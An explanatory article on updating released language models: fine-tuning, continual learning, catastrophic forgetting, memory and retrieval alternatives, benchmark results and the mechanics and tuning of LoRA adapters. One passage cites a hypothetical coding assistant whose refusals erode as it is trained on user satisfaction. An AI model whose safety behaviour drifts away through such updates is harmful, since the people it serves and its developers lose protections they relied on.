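# Updating Part of a Released AI Model: Selective Fine-Tuning and Continual Learning After Deployment

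## Released models, fine-tuning and forgetting: the basic terms

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model. Developers use it to add knowledge, change how a model answers or correct a fault without building a new model. Continual learning is the wider goal of training a model on a sequence of new data while keeping its earlier abilities. Both change the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs, which can damage abilities it already had. Full fine-tuning can change all of these numbers, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes only a small set, either numbers already in the model or new ones added to it.

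### Weights and gradient steps

A language model is a very large formula. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in the formula that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

A spam filter with two weights, *a* and *b*, can show how training works. It scores a message by adding *a* if the message contains the word "free" and *b* if the sender is a colleague. A score of 1 means spam and 0 means not spam. Both weights start at 0. The first training example is a stranger's message that contains "free", so the filter gives it a score of 0, but the correct score is 1.

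Training turns this mistake into a number, the loss, which here is half the squared difference between the filter's score and the correct one. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient for *a* is the error, 0 − 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step raises *a* from 0 to 0.25. The sender is not a colleague, so *b* did not affect the score. Its gradient is therefore 0, and its value does not change. A second step on the same message raises *a* to about 0.44, and many more bring it close to 1.

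Language models have billions of weights and learn through three operations. A forward pass computes the model's probabilities and the loss, a backward pass computes the gradients, and an optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) sets out these operations in equations and code. Freezing a weight means leaving it out of the optimizer's update.

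### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The main kinds of training differ in where the text comes from and what the loss rewards.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a huge collection of documents and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss for a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Krishnamurthy puts the usual amount of text at 1 to 20 trillion tokens.

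Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally keeps this loss but trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to reproduce the answers. The dataset can be much smaller. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who want their own version of a model, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score, or reward, comes from a second model trained on people's rankings of answers. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Such a program is harder to exploit than a reward model, but no such check exists for creative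 writing or conversational manners.

On-policy data is text that the current model produced itself. RL normally trains on it, while SFT usually trains on answers from people or another model. But SFT can also use on-policy data. Krishnamurthy describes a hybrid called rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes several answers to each request, a reward model picks the best one, and ordinary SFT then trains the model on the chosen answers. So when a later comparison finds that RL and SFT have different side effects, the cause could be the loss or the source of the text.

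RL can push a model a long way from where it started, since any output that earns reward becomes more likely, including odd ones. Developers often hold it back with a penalty for moving away from a reference copy, typically the model as it was before RL. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) · log [ p(i) / q(i) ]

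Here p(i) and q(i) are the probabilities that two models give to token i, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the models agree exactly. If the old model gives "yes" and "no" 50% each and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence of the new model from the old is 0.37, using natural logarithms. Swapping the models gives 0.51, so the order matters. RLHF maximises the reward minus a constant times the divergence of the current model from the reference, and a larger constant keeps the two closer. Developers compute the divergence on particular prompts, so a low value does not rule out a large change on other prompts.

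### From training to release

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual life of a language model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Freezing makes the evaluation meaningful because testers examine the same weights that users will get. To change the model, the developer trains a new version away from users, tests it and releases it.

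According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID that a programmer can request stands for one fixed set of weights, and an updated version gets a new ID. Answers can still change slightly when the company changes the safety classifiers, request routing or sampling software it runs around the model. OpenAI likewise offers many models under dated names, and gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available one, unless it needs to act sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Users of chat products have less information, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative complains that developers disclose little about how often the models behind these products change.

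A conversation with a frozen model does not change its weights. The user's message starts a sequence of tokens. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software draws one and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. Everything specific to the conversation is held in that sequence and in temporary calculations based on it. A user can correct the model in one message and get a better answer in the next because the correction is now part of the input. No gradient step has updated the weights, so the model will make the same mistake again in a new chat.

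Memory features do not change a model's weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains that Claude keeps information from chats in a separate database and consults it when needed. The developer or user can delete an entry from such a database. Removing something from the weights is far harder, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says nobody knows how to do it reliably.

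The conversation can still affect a later model. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists when the company may use consumer chats to improve its models, including when users have allowed it or have sent feedback with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Any learning from those chats happens in a later round of training.

### Three things called continual learning

People use "continual learning" for at least three arrangements, and claims about whether it has arrived often depend on which one they mean.

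In **periodic central updates**, the developer gathers new data, trains a new version and releases it to everyone. This is the standard practice in late 2026 and the one the documentation above describes. Some researchers would not count it as continual learning, since each version stays fixed after release. But it raises the same technical problem whenever the developer starts from the old weights, because the new training can erase what the model learned before.

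With **frequent updates from live use**, a developer trains a model on people's reactions to its output and soon deploys the new weights to those same people. Training continues during deployment, so an evaluation goes out of date as the weights change. The best-known public case is the code editor Cursor, whose models are retrained at short intervals on users' reactions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for the large general-purpose models and was probably some way off. Anthropic promises to keep the weights under each model ID fixed, which rules out continual learning for the models that the promise covers.

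**Separate updates for each user or customer.** Each customer gets a private version of a shared model, and training it doesn't change anyone else's. Companies have sold this for years, often using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. Microsoft uses LoRA for its cloud customers' fine-tuning jobs, and Transformer reports that Google lets customers do the same with its Gemini models. After an OpenAI announcement in May 2026, the software vendor Tessl wrote on its blog that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini and that Amazon's cloud still offered it for Claude, though a vendor's blog is weaker evidence than the companies' own pages. The buyers are mostly businesses. Chat products adapt to an individual mainly through stored text.

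OpenAI is leaving much of this third business. Under its published timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, which may be soon. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models that the company's guide lists for SFT, shut down on January 14, 2027, along with all customers' fine-tuned versions, so a version trained in the first days of January would last less than two weeks. Customers who fine-tune an openly downloadable model on their own machines don't face this problem, because they hold the base weights.

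### Why new training erases old abilities

Forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability through later training, is a problem in all three arrangements. Researchers call it catastrophic when the loss is fast and large. The idea is usually traced to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989) by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They taught a small neural network sums that involve the number one, then trained it on sums that involve the number two. The network lost the ability to do the first set as it learned the second.

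The cause is that different abilities share weights, and the spam filter is large enough to show it. After training on strangers' messages, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Suppose that the owner now trains it only on colleagues' messages that contain "free", for which the correct score is 0. The filter begins by scoring them 1 + 0 = 1. Both weights contributed to this mistake, so both get the same gradient and fall together:

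| Steps on the new task | *a* | *b* | Colleague's message (correct: 0) | Stranger's message (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 | −0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.56 | −0.44 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Many | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Training on the old task raises *a* towards 1, while training on the new task lowers it. In the second round, only the new task supplies gradients, so *a* falls. The filter fully learns the new rule but half loses the old one, so it can no longer tell whether a stranger's message is spam.

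With *a* at 1 and *b* at −1, the filter would have scored both kinds of message correctly. Training didn't reach these values because lowering *a* didn't increase the error on any example in the new data. If the owner had frozen *a*, training would have changed only *b*, which would have settled at −1. Mixing some strangers' messages into the new data, a technique called replay, would have produced the same values.

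According to Transformer, forgetting is at least as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the tiny networks of over 35 years ago, and some evidence suggests that larger models may forget more. "Inevitable" seems too strong a description of the mechanism. Shared weights make forgetting likely when the new data contain nothing about the old tasks, but how much a model forgets depends on which weights change, how far they change, and what data the model is trained on. In a real model, nobody can read off which weights a given ability depends on, because a language model spreads what it has learned across the whole network, and a single weight may contribute to arithmetic, French grammar and much else.

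A weight that serves other purposes may also contribute to refusing dangerous requests. Developers train safety behaviour into a model through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that no barrier separates the weights involved from the rest. It gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. People who push back on a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so training rewards giving way. After thousands of such exchanges, the assistant refuses less often as a result of ordinary training, with no attacker involved.

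Every update therefore has to balance three aims, which are to learn something new, keep the old abilities and keep the safety behaviour. These aims conflict because a model has to change to learn, and changing it can make it forget. A strong KL penalty, for example, gives some protection against forgetting but slows learning. The aims also need separate tests. In the fine-tuning service that it is now closing, OpenAI advises customers to hold back part of their dataset to test whether the model has learned the task. OpenAI then tests the model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if it fails too often in any of them. A model could pass both tests and still have lost an older ability, such as its French.

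## Deciding whether to change the weights

A developer can prevent the model from forgetting anything by changing the text it receives instead of its weights. This is usually worth trying first because it takes effect at once and is easy to reverse, but some things are hard to teach this way.

### Four alternatives to a weight update

The simplest alternative is a longer prompt that contains the new facts, instructions or worked examples. The model has to process this text on every query, so a 3,000-token style guide attached to 100,000 requests a day adds 300 million tokens a day, although software that reuses calculations for repeated text lowers the cost. Deleting the text undoes the change completely. But the model must work out what the text implies anew for each query. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026),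 three small models given new facts in their prompts answered 91% of questions about a single fact but only 33% of questions about an event's wider consequences.

Retrieval keeps the information in a database and searches it for passages relevant to each query. The cost per query depends mainly on how much text the search returns, and correcting a record changes the next answer. However, the model cannot use a passage the search misses, and it may fail to use one the search finds. Zheng and colleagues tested several elaborate retrieval methods, which averaged 17% accuracy, largely because the model declined to answer 73% of the time, even with relevant facts in the prompt.

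An agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) can also write notes after one session and read them in the next. Writing and reading these notes uses tokens. A note can record a lesson, but the frozen model still has to recognise when the lesson applies. Anyone can delete a bad note, though later notes may repeat its mistake. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists irrelevant search results and polluted notes among the problems that arise as the store of notes grows.

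Compressed context replaces a long text with a shorter substitute, either a written summary or a trained block of the model's internal calculations. The developer compresses the text once, and every later query takes less compute. Compression can lose details, and a compressed manual gives the model no more skill than the full manual did. The developer can undo the change by discarding the substitute.

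The developer pays for the training and testing of a weight update at the start, and the update adds no text to later queries. Restoring the old checkpoint reverses the update but also removes everything else the model has learned since.

### How much agents learn from stored experience

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether agents with frozen weights improve over a series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names, and it scores more if it needs fewer exploratory queries. An agent that remembers what the names mean should get faster, until a reorganisation halfway through makes some of its knowledge wrong. The researchers ran each agent with and without its earlier experience and calculated a gain:

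normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

This measure doesn't credit a strong model for what it could already do. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement. GPT-5.4 with its whole history achieved 20.1% and cost $18.40 per run. When it instead used ACE, a method that maintains a written playbook of lessons, it achieved 8.6% and cost $62.80.

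Asawa and colleagues' results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4 at almost the same price as plain history. The margins of error on Mem0's gain and plain history's gain are each at least 5.9 points.

The choice of tasks also matters, because every memory system will look useless on a test that contains little worth remembering. In *AgentCL*, Shu and colleagues (2026) found that task series deliberately built so that earlier solutions can be reused distinguish good memory designs from bad ones, while ordinary series barely do.

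The design of the memory also matters a lot. In *SCLATE* (2026), which covers ten set-ups and ten models, every form of memory beat having none, but agents with a separate memory system added scored below those using only their built-in notes in 11 of 50 comparisons. One cause of such losses is interference between tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* that notes from one family of code repairs can hurt performance on others. Retrieving notes only within the same family raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method from Meta that revises notes after each task based on how it went. The method beat plain history on three benchmarks. So the poor result for ACE probably has more to do with that system than with notes in general.

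### Eight methods on the same sequences

Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes weights. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared methods that change weights with methods that don't. They turned existing tests into sequences of stages. At each stage, the system gets new training material, updates itself by one of eight methods, and then takes the tests for every stage. Most experiments used one small model, Qwen3-8B.

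| Method | What an update changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The system prompt: it rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best |
| ACE | A written playbook, edited entry by entry |
| SFT | All weights, using given answers |
| SDFT | All weights, with a pull towards the model's own earlier outputs (self-distillation) |
| GRPO | All weights, by RL that compares scored attempts at the same question |
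| SDPO | All weights, by favouring the model's high-scoring attempts over its low-scoring ones |
| Cartridges | A small trained block of compressed context; the model stays frozen |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, temporarily, for each input (test-time training) |

The model had to learn three domains in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions, and answering biology questions. Each had 500 training examples. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The two compression methods learned little.

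**Changing facts.** The training material here was facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and the researchers also tested facts that had stayed the same. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24 out of 1, but it had an advantage because it chose its prompts by their scores on validation questions about changed facts. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, while SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

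That last result mostly disappears in the paper's appendix. Many of the Wikipedia "changes" were reformatting or other edits that contained no new facts. After Harrington and colleagues filtered these out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT did not harm the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, though neither it nor SFT taught the model the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO did best, but they scored only about 0.22 on the final stage, against 0.17 for SDPO's untrained baseline, so even they left most of the new facts unlearned.

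**Slow trends.** The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58%. GRPO got worse, because a noisy reward can reinforce wrong answers, and both prompt methods did worse on future years. The 62% is weak evidence because only one future year, with 50 test reports, remained by the end of the sequence, so SDFT beat a coin toss by about six reports.

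When an agent's state accumulates, each action changes what the agent faces next. In Gmail, for example, it creates a label, renames it and then applies the renamed label to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model completed none of these chains before SFT. After SFT with LoRA on a larger model's successful runs, it completed 40.0% of them, but only 6.7% of ten-step chains. The two methods were tested on different models and only SFT had a stronger teacher, so the figures do not show which is better.

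No method performed best in every setting. The ranking could change with more training, since the weight-update methods had only about 16 gradient steps per stage in the first three settings.

### Facts from invented events

Zheng and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, focused on facts. Tests based on real news go out of date once newer models have trained on it, and altered facts, such as placing the United Kingdom in Oceania, contradict much of what a model has already learned. To avoid both problems, they built ParallelEvents, a set of 41 invented events from 2030 to 2035, including elections, disasters and a football World Cup.

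The Synapse training method uses GPT-4.1 to turn the new facts into news articles and practice questions. The small model trains first on the articles, then on pairs of good and bad answers, where the bad ones are outdated, made up or needlessly evasive. Some questions have no known answer, so the model also learns when to decline. Half of the answer pairs in the final mix are general ones, which protect the model's older abilities.

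After an update with 542 facts, Synapse answered 73.7% of questions correctly on Llama 3.1 8B. LoRA and single-layer fine-tuning averaged 12%, and four methods that edit weights for specific facts scored between 1.5% and 9.2%. The paper's headline gain of 14.23 points comes from a harder comparison, with methods that put facts in the prompt, averaged over three models. The detailed results for Llama show where lookup was still better:

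| Method | Single fact | Chain of facts | Consequences | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 retrieved facts | 95.5% | 44.0% | 41.4% | 64.2% |
| All 542 facts in the prompt | 92.9% | 53.5% | 29.3% | 62.4% |
| Synapse | 87.5% | 44.2% | 84.3% | 73.7% |
| Synapse and 10 retrieved facts | 98.5% | 54.8% | 76.9% | 79.8% |

Retrieval led by 8 points on questions about single facts, and putting every fact in the prompt led by 9 points on questions that chain facts together. Exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed, accounted for 64.5% of the cases in which retrieval beat Synapse. Giving the trained model ten retrieved facts fixed these errors, but it lost some accuracy on questions about consequences.

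Synapse's whole advantage therefore comes from questions about consequences. An answer to one of these counts as correct if it names one relevant effect and the right trend. The prompt-based methods declined to answer 44% of these questions, so some of Synapse's gain may come from answering more often. But the retrieval methods did no better with access to the same synthetic material, so the extra text alone cannot explain the gain. Zheng and colleagues inserted the facts in a single batch and have not tested whether the model retains them after later updates.

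### The dispute over learning on the job

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that weight updates from real use are necessary. RL works best when a model can attempt the same task thousands of times in identical simulated conditions, but nobody can replay an election campaign or the founding of a company that way. The most useful information appears only in deployment, when a model encounters an organisation's habits and makes its own mistakes, and a frozen model keeps none of it. Patel adds that stored context cannot grow for ever, and that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalise. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer.

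Patel also sets out the opposing case. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, but a large enough context window could hold six months of experience. Training is very inefficient, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Models also keep getting better at learning within a session. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform the world without continual learning.

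Anthropic's researchers are on record about how hard continual learning is, though people often count them on this side. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that it may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither man said in these statements that long context will be the solution. Developers still normally freeze their models between releases, so Douglas's forecast has not yet come true.

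Amodei told Patel that a model can get worse on long inputs if its developer trained it on short ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks do not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark is equally consistent with the opposing case, since developers could train on longer inputs.

The experiments give Patel some support. In the Gmail test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed 7% of three-step chains with a million-token window, while DeepSeek V3.2 completed 30% with a window about an eighth as long. Both models are now old, and Flash-Lite was a cheap one. In *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026), updating both the weights and the stored experience beat using stored experience alone by 12 to 14 points in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science. But those models were small and their tasks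 were short, while the dispute is about the best models doing months of work.

### Three requests

Whether a company changes the weights depends mostly on whether it needs the model to recall material exactly or to learn a skill, how often the material changes, and how many queries will use it.

**A changed price list** belongs in a database, where an employee can correct a record in seconds. Synapse got one in eight single-fact questions wrong and was least reliable on numbers. Its largest update, with 1,536 facts, took 51 hours to prepare and 22.5 hours to train on two high-end chips. At that size, a weekly update would take up over 40% of each week. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) also describes models that learn a fact from one form of sentence but fail to produce it when the request takes another form.

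**A new house style** should start as a prompt with the rules and a few edited examples. Neither Harrington and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested writing style, so the case for training depends on cost and reliability. If the guide is long, there are many requests, and editors still find the same mistakes, SFT on a set of well-edited documents is a reasonable next step. A house style rarely changes, so one update may last for years, or at least until the company changes models.

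**A new programming language** is the strongest candidate for a weight update. The company should still first try giving the model retrieved documentation and letting it run its code and read the error messages, which may be enough for occasional use. For daily use, the model needs habits that carry over to unfamiliar programs, and RL can train these by using the compiler and tests to score the model's attempts. The training mix should include older programming languages and general tasks, and the company should test those again afterwards. It should also keep the documentation in the database, because function names and version numbers are exact facts and will change with the next release.

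## Adding small trainable matrices to a frozen model

A company can train a model by keeping every original weight frozen and training only a small set of new weights, called an adapter. The most widely used method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*.

Older adapters had drawbacks. In 2019, Neil Houlsby and colleagues inserted small trainable layers between a model's existing ones. The hardware has to run these layers one after another, which delays the answer. When Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on a single short input, two versions of this design added 21% and 30% to the running time. Prefix tuning, introduced in 2021, trains a block of numbers that the model processes as if it came before the user's text. The block leaves less room for the input, and adding more trainable weights sometimes makes the results worse.

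### How LoRA represents a change

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. During a forward pass, the model multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a matrix, W, to get a new list. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W independently. LoRA freezes W and adds a product of two thinner matrices to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank r and a constant α that scales the change. Training adjusts only A and B.

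At rank 1, every row of the change BA must be a multiple of the row A. For a three-by-three matrix, if B is a column containing 1, 2 and 0, and A is (3, 0, 1), the rows of BA are (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers determine all nine entries. At rank 2, each row can be a mixture of two rows, and a high enough rank allows any change.

The larger the matrix, the smaller the share of its weights LoRA trains at a given rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.39% of that number. At rank 64, it trains 3.1%.

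Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is therefore zero, and the model with its new adapter gives exactly the same outputs as before. If G is the gradient for the whole matrix W′, the gradients for the two thin matrices are:

gradient for B = (α/r) · G Aᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) · Bᵀ G

The symbol ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. The first step changes only B, because A's gradient has B as a factor and B is still zero. From the second step on, both can change. If A also started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025) argues that starting B at zero also steers training towards small, low-rank changes, where the best solutions lie.

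LoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning because the optimizer stores extra numbers only for the weights it trains. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

The saving in computation is smaller. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) counts the multiplications for an N × N weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning needs 3N² per token: N² for the forward pass, N² to pass gradients back to earlier layers, and N² to compute the gradient for W. LoRA replaces the last N² with 6Nr. With N at 4,096, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 79% at rank 256. Fewer multiplications do not always make training faster. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 about 25% faster with LoRA, but *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024)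 found that LoRA tended to run slower than full fine-tuning in standard software.

After training, the developer can merge the adapter by calculating W′ once and saving it in place of W. The merged model runs at the same speed as the original, but its file is just as large. The developer can instead keep A and B in their own file. The server then computes Wx and (α/r)BAx and adds the results, which takes slightly more computation for every token.

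### Rank and capacity

An adapter's rank determines how much it can hold. Thinking Machines Lab tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Each run made one pass through data from one of two public collections, one of instructions and the other of worked reasoning. For each rank, the lab tried a range of learning rates and kept the best result. It compared losses instead of test scores because losses are less noisy.

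The loss fell along nearly the same curve with full fine-tuning and with high-rank adapters. Low-rank adapters followed this curve at first, then improved more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. When an adapter runs out of capacity, its loss keeps falling, but less than a larger adapter's would on the same examples. A developer watching only one run could mistake this for the ordinary flattening of a loss curve, so a second run at a higher rank is a useful check.

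Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity directly by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, with each sequence containing exactly 704 bits of information. One random sequence doesn't help predict another, so any improvement on chance must come from storage. On a small model, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. The largest model they tested had 1.5 billion weights, and the amounts stored were still rising slowly when training stopped.

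If each adapter weight stores 2 bits, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising a typical dataset takes about one bit per token, so this adapter could memorise about 80 million tokens. Learning a general skill from the same text should take less capacity.

Experiments on business tasks suggest that fairly low ranks are enough for a few thousand examples. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, trained adapters for clinical note-taking. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), a later study from the same company, used 5,000 examples and found small gains up to about rank 64. Raising the rank from 64 to 128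 nearly doubled the trained weights but lowered the loss by less than 0.001 per token. Rank 8 had a loss 0.006 to 0.010 higher than rank 64, so it gave the correct token up to 1% less probability.

Researchers disagree about whether low-rank adapters store more information per weight. Tan and colleagues measured 2.4 bits per weight at rank 1 and 3.4 at rank 16, whereas *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that lower ranks can store more for their size. The results probably differ because of how full the adapters were. Tan and colleagues gave each adapter more than it could hold, but a high-rank adapter trained on a modest amount of text has spare capacity, so it stores less per weight.

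RL needs very little capacity, since each scored attempt supplies only about one bit of information. On mathematics problems, Thinking Machines Lab matched full fine-tuning using a rank-1 adapter. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of the company's training software, repeats the comparison on the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3. Over 500 steps, the rank-1 adapter reached the same reward as full fine-tuning and used much less memory, though the reward was measured only on the training problems.

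### Which layers to adapt

Language models usually alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately and contain most of the weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, for simplicity, and many later researchers did the same.

Thinking Machines Lab found that adapting only the attention layers works less well than adapting the MLP layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP-only adapter of rank 128 reached a lower loss than an attention-only adapter of rank 256, although the two had almost the same number of weights (0.24 and 0.25 billion). Adapting both kinds of layer was no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning and on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs and uses a few of them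 for each token. Biderman and colleagues had already seen the same pattern when they trained Llama 2 on programming questions.

Capacity is part of the explanation, since Tan and colleagues found that MLP adapters store 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of equal size. But attention-only adapters also learn more slowly from datasets far too small to fill them. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that the layers with the most weights most affect how the outputs change early in training, so an adapter has to cover them to behave like full fine-tuning.

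### Learning rate and batch size

A learning rate that suits full fine-tuning is far too low for LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA's was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. For runs of under about 100 steps, the lab's preliminary estimate is 15 times. The matrix B starts at zero, so changes to A barely affect the output at first, and a short run needs a higher rate to compensate.

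The best learning rate depends little on the rank r. BA is the sum of r products, each of one column of B and one row of A, so dividing it by r gives their average. A higher rank averages more products but doesn't alter the expected size of the first change.

O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, rather than 10 times. The best rate for LoRA was 0.001 on every model from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, against about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. They tried rates roughly three times apart, so the nearest other ratios they could have found were 10 and 100. They also lowered the rate gradually during each run, whereas Thinking Machines Lab kept it constant. When O'Neill and colleagues repeated some runs with a constant rate, results became clearly worse at 0.001 but hardly changed at 0.0003. With a constant rate, LoRA's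 best rate would therefore probably have been about 0.0003, which is ten times their best rate for full fine-tuning.

The constant α also affects the size of each step, and the advice on it conflicts. Biderman and colleagues recommend twice the rank. At rank 256, they got much better results with an α of 512 than with 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines Lab kept α at 32 for all ranks and could not find anything better. O'Neill and colleagues also got their best results with 32, but they compared it only with 16 and 64, at rank 64 and one learning rate. They did not try 128, which is twice the rank.

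Thinking Machines Lab found that, on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size (the number of examples the optimizer uses for each step) grew, and that a higher rank did not help. The lab suspects that the product BA is harder to optimize than a whole matrix. The problem is fairly easy to avoid, since the gap was small at a batch size of 32 and both methods did best with small batches.

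A badly chosen learning rate can make large batches seem to hurt performance. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that when Gemma 3 1B was trained on mathematics with LoRA at a fixed rate of 0.0002, the score fell from 20.0 to 15.9 as the batch size rose from 16 to 128. With the best rate for each batch size, the score stayed between 20.0 and 20.5. A badly chosen rate probably does not explain the gap at Thinking Machines Lab, which tuned the rate separately for each condition. According to *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026), the best batch size depends much more on the amount of data than on the rank or the model's size, so a developer can search for it with less compute by using a small model.

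### How much LoRA learns and forgets

Thinking Machines Lab concludes that LoRA with the right settings learns as well as full fine-tuning in most training after pretraining. Biderman and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion a year earlier. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming and on mathematics, using up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary documents in some runs and 73 to 103 million tokens of questions and answers in others. They measured learning with programming problems or school mathematics, and forgetting with three older tests of common sense and science.

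| Training data | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, LoRA | Old abilities, full fine-tuning | Old abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code documents | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Mathematics documents | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Code questions | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.509 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

All LoRA scores are for rank 256 except the 0.509, which is for rank 64. The scores for new skills are the best each method reached, so they can come from shorter training than the scores for old abilities in the same row.

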